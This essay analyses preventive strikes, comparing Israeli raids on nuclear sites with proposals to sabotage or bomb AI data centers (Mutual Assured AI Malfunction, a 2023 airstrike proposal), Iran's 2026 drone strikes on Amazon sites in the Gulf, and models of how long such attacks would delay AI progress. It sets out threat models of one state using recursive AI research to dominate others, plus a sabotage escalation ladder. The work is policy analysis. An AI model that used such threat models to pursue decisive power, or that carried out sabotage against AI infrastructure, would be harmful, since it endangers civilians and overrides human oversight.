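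Knowledge is the hardest of these to destroy. Israel tried in 2025 by killing scientists in their homes. This may have slowed weapon design more than enrichment, which thousands of Iranians have worked on for decades. Reiter notes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea learned from Osirak to hide and scatter their plants. A raid on one country can therefore reduce how long a later raid delays another country's program.

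How long a strike delayed a program seems to have depended mostly on whether the country was free to rebuild. Hussein wanted a bomb as much as ever in 1991, and the American-led air campaign missed much of his program. Inspectors with the power to search Iraq then found and dismantled it, while sanctions kept him from buying replacements. A civil war kept Syria from rebuilding. In both countries, something other than the raid made the delay last, though with so few cases this could be a coincidence.

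In Iran the attackers have tried to limit that freedom by bombing again. After six months, the 2026 war was draining American military stocks and political support, and Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz (Ben Ari 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). In the strike test, if living with an Iranian bomb would do 10 units of harm a year, an eight-month delay prevents less than 7 units. A strike that itself does 10 units of harm therefore fails the test if the attacker has to repeat it every eight months, even if it works every time.

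Delays secured by agreement also have to be maintained. Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal for about three and a half years from early 2016, with inspectors in its enrichment plants. That is longer than most estimates of the delay caused by the 2025 strikes. But Iran began exceeding the limits about a year after the United States withdrew, and some of them would have expired eventually even if every party had complied.

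## Who has proposed attacking AI data centers, and has it happened?

In the 2026 war, Iran fired drones at data centers as well as American bases. By then, writers on AI policy had been arguing for three years about attacking data centers for another reason, to stop a rival country from building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Nobody has publicly reported an attack with that purpose.

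### Why compare a data center to a reactor?

Companies train AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. A rival can see these sites and could, in principle, bomb them.

The comparison also rests on the belief that AI could make one country far more powerful than its rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a country could reach it quickly by letting AI systems do AI research without human help, a process they call intelligence recursion. Each generation of AI would design a better one, so a country that began a few months ahead might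 end up far ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". With a big enough lead, a country might invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond to them, and perhaps find a way around their nuclear deterrents.

Anyone who believes this faces an extreme form of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The rival also has limited time to strike, because a country that already has superintelligence could probably defend itself against any attack.

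Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the premise that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could be enough if recursion works. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so a government that attacked on this theory would be acting on a forecast.

### From enforcing a ban to deterring a race

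The best-known early proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium on developing the most capable systems. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he wanted the countries that signed it to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a strike would enforce a ban that also applied to the countries that launched the strike.

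*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, started instead from rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

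MAIM is partly a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built something that threatened its survival, and that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the deterrent already exists. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay on the paper, invites Americans to imagine that Beijing had taken the lead and consider how Washington might reasonably respond.

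It is also a recommendation, because the same governments could manage this danger better than they would by default. They would discuss in advance which projects they found intolerable, agree on ways to inspect each other's data centers, and make clear how their responses would escalate. The responses would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, so their proposal relies mostly on the milder steps for deterrence.

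In a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Both are preventive by Levy's definitions, and the word "preemption" again makes an attack sound easier to justify.

### Knowing when to attack

A threat deters best when both sides can tell what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested one trigger, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a government could respond. AI that writes software might be a short step from AI that produces a decisive weapon, much as uranium enriched to 60 percent is a short step from weapons grade.

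A country could also approach the limit in small steps. Better models speed up human researchers a little at a time, and no single improvement would seem worth a war. A model trained to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its makers did not intend that. They often cannot predict how good a model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all this. This difficulty is the main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

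Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if the rival already takes the threat seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. For example, American generals have indicated that the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

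The analogy is weaker than it looks. Everybody would know within minutes if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, but outsiders might not find out for months that a company's AI systems had taken over its research, and they could then argue about whether it had really happened. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that continuing talks, and mild sabotage early on, would make each side's limits clearer. That might work between governments that want to understand each other, but it would help less if a government suspected it was being deceived.

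### Delay or denial?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises the government on defense, has published some of the work most critical of MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised in 2025. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe.

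MIRI doubts that the milder forms of sabotage would achieve much either. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, so sabotage would delay the project without ending it. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI programs, but both programs continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in a game risk nothing by continuing.

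Whether the threat of delay deters a government depends on how much it wants superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 10. If the only penalty is losing the project, the government will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If the chance is 50 percent, going ahead is still worth a net 40, so its rivals would have to threaten at least 40 units of further harm to deter it.

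MIRI expects governments to end up making such threats. To deter a state that believes it is competing for world dominance, they would have to threaten things it values besides its AI program, which is much more likely to lead to a general war. MIRI allows that a cautious government might give up a project with a high chance of failing, even if the gamble was a good one on average.

RAND's critics made a related point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its program under threat loses about as much as it would if it were attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a country that tried. The country would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and it might choose less dangerous methods. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions to its rivals.

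They doubt that any state would persist against a response as strong as the one they propose. But their reply falls back on two lesser aims, slowing a determined rival and learning about its intentions. Both are worthwhile, but they fall well short of preventing superintelligence, and a government could pursue them without threatening anyone's data centers.

### Would MAIM make war more likely?

Mazarr and his colleagues feared most that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misreading. A country that thought it was about to reach superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, because success would protect it from attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, while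 nuclear peace depended on both knowing that a first strike was futile.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence or a sudden breakthrough could lead to an early or mistaken attack, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say would create these dangers even if no one had proposed MAIM. They also say that MAIM never depended on retaliation, so its differences from nuclear deterrence do not count against it. They argue that governments are less likely to panic if they have discussed their limits and can inspect each other's sites.

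The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants countries to disperse, conceal and harden theirs so that nobody is tempted to attack it. He also wants the United States and China to commit formally not to strike each other's AI programs, and to invest enough that neither falls far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise favors making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down.

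Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable. They say a state that hardens its AI program and refuses to be transparent confirms its belligerent intentions. A government that buried its data centers could therefore be following RAND's advice and, by MAIM's reasoning, giving its rivals grounds to escalate.

The safer policy depends largely on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one side has to attack or submit, though such a moment might come if recursion works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

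Leaders' beliefs matter as much as who is right. Mazarr reports that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and that most Chinese experts do not see a moment of grave disadvantage approaching. This counts against the claim that MAIM already describes how the great powers behave. Neither government has made the threat MAIM describes, and neither seems to expect the danger soon, so the threat is probably not restraining anyone yet.

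MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states won't accept unrestricted AI development. It would impose limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Other countries could monitor those steps more easily, but the limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

### The attacks on Amazon

After the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Iran may have aimed at the Bahrain site and missed, or may have been attacking something else nearby.

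In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, AWS said that "objects" had struck one of the UAE sites at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, while they put it out. AWS did not confirm that the objects were drones until late on 2 March. Fortune (2026) reports that the strikes also damaged the buildings and that water used on the fires caused some of the harm. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

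People in the UAE lost access to many apps that ran on Amazon's cloud, including banking and food delivery apps. Services there were still disrupted eleven days later. Reuters, cited in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again in late March, although w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found that Amazon's public status page did not list this as a new event. Further damage in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain operation offline. Strikes also hit data centers inside Iran, and Iran threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a very large AI data center planned by OpenAI and its partners. Of these sites, Stargate most resembles the kind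 of target that MAIM's supporters have in mind, but the threat was part of a war that had begun for other reasons.

### Moving the work elsewhere

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers with their own power supplies, so that customers who use several zones can keep their services running if one is lost. In Bahrain, the damage affected more than one zone, and AWS said it was more than the design could withstand.

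From the first days, AWS urged customers to copy their data and move their work to other regions, and most did. Those who did not, or could not, had to wait until 15 September, when AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and will say more about Bahrain in early 2027. AWS told customers that it had "exhausted every option" for the Bahrain data, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

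The attacks did lasting harm to some customers but little to Amazon's overall business. In the second quarter of 2026, with the Bahrain region offline, AWS took in $42.2 billion, which put it on course for a record year. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Companies could move websites and databases out of the Gulf because Amazon had room for them elsewhere. An AI developer that lost its largest training site might have much more trouble replacing it.

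The UAE has been considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the biggest AI sites could not easily go underground. Drone attacks give governments in the region a reason to try anyway, even if none of them is thinking about superintelligence.

### Iran's reasons and the law

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Iranian state television said instead that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Neither mentioned stopping an American breakthrough in AI. The targets were commercial sites serving customers in the Gulf, which a government trying to slow American AI development would have had little reason to choose.

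It is unclear whether any military was using the Gulf data centers. The American armed forces buy cloud services from Amazon, but their rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on American bases. The lawyers at Just Security found no public evidence that a military was storing files or running AI systems at the Gulf sites. If one was using them, the lawyers thought it was more likely to be running AI, because AI used in combat works better when the computers are close by.

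The law of armed conflict protects a data center unless it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Having been used to train a military AI model is not enough either, unless armed forces are using the site now or plan to. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian. The lawyers concluded that the strikes on the Amazon sites were unlawful if no military was using the sites or was almost certain to do so.

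If a military was using the data centers, Iran may still have had to consider damage to the civilian servers inside them, but lawyers disagree about this. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a legitimate target, so an attacker need not count that damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh it against the military gain. Under the Red Cross's view, backups make a strike harder to justify, because destroying one copy of a file gains little when the enemy has another. Lawyers also disagree about whether data legally counts as an object, so it is unclear whether an attacker must consider the permanent loss of civilian records.

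Just Security's analysis covers how countries may legally fight once they are at war, and deliberately leaves out whether they may legally start one. A country that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would have to answer that question first. A half-trained model would probably not meet the test that Gill applied to Iran.

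## How far do the nuclear cases apply to AI data centers?

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their reactors and enrichment plants. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have them. That may be enough to keep either from bombing the other's data centers. AI programs also differ from reactors in how much of them a bomb can destroy.

| Condition | Osirak and al-Kibar | Iran in 2025 | AI in the United States or China |
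|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizable threshold | Reactor start-up | None, because enrichment advances by degrees | Disputed even among insiders |
| Visible progress | Building visible, purpose less certain | Inspectors measured most of the uranium | Buildings visible, work inside mostly secret |
| Single chokepoint | One reactor | A few plants, plus buried uranium | Many sites, but concentrated chip supply |
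| Time to rebuild | Years, with foreign help | Months to years | A year or more for a large site, but work can move |
| Surviving knowledge and copies | Iraq's scientists survived | Uranium and long experience | Methods and model files, copied widely |
| Civilian use | Little | Little at the enrichment plants | Heavy, and mixed with military use |
| Power to retaliate | Limited for Iraq, serious for Syria | Missiles and weakened allies | Nuclear weapons |

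Unlike a reactor, which endangers people nearby if it is bombed after it goes hot, a data center is about as safe to bomb the week after it opens as the week before. The harm from losing it grows gradually as it gains civilian users. Anyone who claims that the chance to strike an AI project will soon pass is therefore relying on a forecast of what the AI will soon be able to do.

### What could an attacker see?

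AI companies have begun to define their own thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already had.

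She based that partly on an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and had been given extensive access to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. A foreign spy who stole all of the evidence would face the same uncertainty.

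A better measure may be coming. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He warned that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Even a perfect measure would help a rival government only if that government trusted the companies to report it honestly.

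Outsiders can see AI data centers far more easily than nuclear sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. Blurred fan blades and a wisp of vapor suggested that the buildings were running. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

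A determined analyst can find a large site and estimate its size to within roughly a factor of two. Estimates for the whole country are less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published figures for China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Cooling units also look the same whether the chips below them are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions.

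### What would survive?

Kaplan wrote in the same December article that better algorithms, more than extra computing, had driven the recent growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Taiwan's 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that more efficient training can produce more capable models with the same computing power or less.

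That requires little hardware. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, the Horinger site could do 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and 10,000 chips could do it in less than ten months. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 10,000 chips would need about 21 megawatts. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that a traditional data center needs 20 megawatts or more and that the world has over 10,000 data centers. An attacker would therefore have trouble picking out the right one.

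This worried people who hope for agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing sites. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the announcement "really bad news" for such agreements. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest could have taken more, and that the next dangerous capabilities might still require a very large site. He could be right, but then a strike on such a site would have to come before a rival learned to develop the same capabilities at a smaller one.

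Finished models are also hard to destroy because they are files. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best model that companies offered to the public. The best American one was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January at four months. If bombs destroyed every copy of every private model, researchers could start again from a public one that was a few months behind. They would lose more if the companies' unreleased models are much further ahead, which Raschka says is possible.

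Nothing comparable survived at al-Kibar. Iraq kept its scientists after 1981, but it could not download a reactor.

A data center's work can also move to another site, as it did after the attacks on Amazon. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients, so an attacker cannot reliably tell whether a site is doing military work. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), stresses that the same data centers carry military and civilian work. An attacker might knock a country's banks offline and learn only afterwards that the AI model it feared was being trained elsewhere.

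Some of a country's computing power is abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centers is equivalent to about a million H100s this year and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. Strikes on China would not affect this capacity, but the governments that host those data centers could cut off access without military action.

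### How long might a strike delay AI?

Nobody has bombed a leading AI developer's main site, so any estimate of the delay a strike would cause has to come from a model. Replacing the building would take the longest. Everlyn and colleagues cite a construction time of 12 months for 100 megawatts of capacity in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has a capacity of 170 megawatts and a cost of $6.4 billion. Two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates were still out of service more than six months after Iran's drone strikes. But research can continue elsewhere during reconstruction.

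Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that gives a rough idea of the cost. Progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If a developer loses half its research computing and keeps all its researchers, its progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its former speed. After a year, the developer is about three months behind where it would have been.

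Labor can also include AI systems, which need chips to run. If AI did all the research on the same chips, losing half of them would halve both inputs and so halve the speed of research. The table shows the delay if replacing what was lost takes a year.

| Research computing lost | Delay if people do the research | Delay if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 17 days | 5 weeks |
| 50 percent | 3 months | 6 months |
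| 90 percent | 8 months | 11 months |

These figures depend on an equation that was not designed to model air raids. They may be too high, because a company could move chips from paying customers to its researchers. They could be too low if an attack also killed engineers or wrecked the power grid. Still, losing any one site would probably delay a large country by weeks. Horinger, one of the biggest AI sites in China, holds about 11 percent of the main type of Huawei chip it uses, and China has other chips as well.

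### The strike test for a reactor and a data center

The table below applies the strike test to both kinds of target. Its numbers are invented, except for the data center's delay, which comes from the first row of the table above. In this example, the attacker fears a rival's superior AI ten times as much as a rival's first nuclear bomb.

| | Lone reactor in a weak state | One of many data centers in a nuclear-armed state |
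|---|---|---|
| Odds of destroying the target | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Delay | 5 years | 0.05 years |
| Harm prevented per year | 10 | 100 |
| Benefit of the strike | 40 | 4 |
| Harm from striking | 15 | 300 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

With these numbers, the strike on the data center fails because it buys too little delay. Even if the target could not retaliate, which would remove the 300 for the risk of war with a nuclear power, the harm from striking would be 15 and the benefit only 4. If the 300 stayed and the strike bought five years, as it does for the reactor, the benefit would rise to 400 and the strike would pass.

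How far the nuclear cases apply depends on how much the attacker fears the AI. If it feared superior AI no more than a first bomb, five years of delay would be worth only 40, and fear of retaliation would also be decisive. A government could justify a strike for 18 days of delay if it put the harm at more than 7,500 a year, 750 times the figure for the bomb. Some people who expect superintelligence to end their country's independence might accept a number like that, but they would still have to explain what they would do when the 18 days were over.

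Hitting more sites helps less than one might expect. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of a rival's research computing and the rival needed two years to replace it, the delay would be about 1.3 years. With even odds of success, the expected benefit is 65 on a scale where a year of delay counts as 100. The harm would probably be far above 300 on the same scale, because the attacker would have to bomb targets all over a nuclear-armed country.

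### The best case for the analogy

The best argument for taking the analogy seriously is that a short delay could matter much more in a race than the strike test assumes. The test values each year of delay equally, which makes sense for a bomb that a country might hold for decades. But if the first country to automate AI research would gain a lasting advantage, and the leading country is three months ahead, a three-month delay would erase its lead. An attacker could cause that delay by halving the leader's research computing for a year, according to the equation above.

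Hardware also remains important. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even while crediting algorithms for most of the recent gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many better algorithms help much only in very large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. A country that kept its algorithms but lost its biggest sites might not be able to get the full benefit of those algorithms. The table of delays also shows that bombing chips does more damage when AI does more of the research.

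The largest sites are becoming easier to identify. Vogt and Kollars list an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. They worry that much of an economy could come to depend on a few dozen such sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that protecting a big AI project from sabotage would raise its cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that a hardened site would be very difficult to enlarge later.

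Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia, the leading designer, relies mainly on a single manufacturer, TSMC, whose most advanced plants are in Taiwan. Destroying those plants would do much more lasting damage than destroying a data center, but it would not affect chips already installed, so the delay would be small at first. It would also deprive the attacker and everyone else of the chips, which may deter the United States more than China, since American export controls already limit what China can buy.

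### The best case against it

China's position is good evidence that a chip shortage does not hold a country back for long. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Yet by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind. If a country can stay that close with so much less domestic hardware, bombing that cut a rival's hardware to a similar level might also set it back by only months.

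The comparison is not quite fair, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips and rented computing, and because following is easier than leading when a follower can copy methods that others have already tested. A country that lost its chips while in the lead might slow down more, but it would then become a follower and could copy others in the same way.

Supporters of the analogy also have to show that a strike would be both urgent and useful. It would be urgent only if AI were improving so fast that a few months mattered, and useful only if the target could not recover in those months. Fast progress from better algorithms would make a strike more urgent but also make recovery easier, because the algorithms would survive the bombing and let the target do more with what is left. A strike would be more useful against large, fixed sites full of scarce chips, but only as long as the next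 advance requires them.

On present evidence, the case against striking a single data center in the United States or China is stronger than the case for it. This conclusion is fairly secure because several separate differences from the nuclear cases support it. An attack on chip manufacturing is harder to judge because it could cause years of delay.

### What would fear of permanent inferiority lead to?

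Under declining-power theory, a government that expects to fall permanently behind in AI may have reason to fight, but only if war would not destroy too much of what is at stake. In Powell's model, if war would destroy half of the prize, preventive war would require the odds of winning to shift by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. So the model never predicts preventive war between states that expect it to ruin them both, however fast one is rising.

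The theory of preventive war does leave room for less drastic measures. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can provoke a limited preventive strike. Under the theory, a nuclear-armed state that is losing an AI race could be expected to turn to espionage, hacking and perhaps deniable sabotage. It could also be expected to try to catch up, for example by renting foreign chips, which is less dangerous than bombing them.

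That restraint could disappear if AI undermined nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might find missiles and submarines that now survive by hiding, which would reduce the risk of retaliation after a first strike. A state that expected to lose its deterrent this way would have reason to act while its weapons still deterred its rival. The paper adds that even the appearance of such an ability could be destabilizing. A leader might therefore act on a mistaken belief that his deterrent was about to fail.

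In prospect theory, people judge losses against a reference point and take more risks to avoid them. A Chinese leader who is used to being a few months behind might not experience another year behind as a loss, but an American leader who regards first place as normal would experience parity as one. The theory therefore suggests that the leading country could be the more reckless one if its lead seemed certain to disappear, even though a comparison of hardware alone would suggest the country with less computing power.

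The psychological effect could change the decision only within a narrow range. In the earlier example, a leader who maximizes expected value would strike if failure were less than about 1.7 times as bad as waiting, while one who follows prospect theory would strike if it were less than about 2.1 times as bad. A leader who thinks nuclear war is ten times worse than being second in AI would wait under either theory, and one who thinks the two are equally bad would strike under either. The decision therefore depends more on how bad leaders believe inferiority would be than on how they feel about risk.

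### Hidden progress and mistaken strikes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by saying that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Debs and Monteiro showed that this kind of uncertainty is dangerous because a lack of evidence does little to reassure an attacker that knows a program could be hidden.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret crash program. If such a program needed an enormous site, satellites might have a 90 percent chance of spotting it, and finding nothing should lower the government's estimate to about 2 percent. If the program could fit into ordinary data centers, the chance of spotting it might be only 20 percent, and finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 17 percent. Under the earlier example's rule of attacking whenever the probability exceeds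 10 percent, the government would attack in the second case but not the first, despite finding nothing in either. More efficient training makes the second case more likely.

The government in that example knew where to strike and was sure of success. A government that cannot find the program does not know what to bomb, which makes a strike less likely. Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken attacks to fall mainly on weaker targets, because force works against them, so a small country with one huge data center may be in more danger of a mistaken air raid than China is. Cyberattacks are cheaper and less likely to start a war, so governments may launch them on much weaker evidence.

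*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a system of mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's program and do enough damage to it, and that it is very uncertain whether such a system will come about. At present, it is doubtful that each side can see enough, and attacks short of a large one look unlikely to do enough damage. An army that relied on a data center to track its enemies might also mistake the center's loss for the start of a wider war.

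### Osirak or the Chinese bomb?

American restraint toward China in 1963 and 1964 is a closer precedent than Osirak for an AI race between great powers, because the attacker would again doubt that it could destroy the whole program. American analysts also misjudged which Chinese plant mattered most. A government that tracks a rival's AI progress by counting cooling towers could make a similar mistake if the rival's main advance is in its algorithms.

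China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, but it has them now, which makes an attack less likely. The Soviet Union is a closer comparison because it already had atomic bombs, first tested in 1949, when it was developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States did not attack to stop it. Both countries were trying to build the hydrogen bomb at the same time, as the United States and China are now doing with advanced AI.

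But the hydrogen bomb left deterrence in place, since each side could still retaliate. Past restraint is therefore a poor guide to how a government would act if it believed its rival's AI was about to end deterrence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists better precedents than either for sabotage short of bombing, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. It also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped some of their own warships, as a model for dismantling data centers by agreement.

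Osirak remains the better comparison for a very large data center in a country that has no nuclear weapons and depends on foreign chips. Losing the data center could set that country back years. But the supplier could usually stop such a project by refusing to sell the chips, as France could have stopped Osirak by withholding the fuel.
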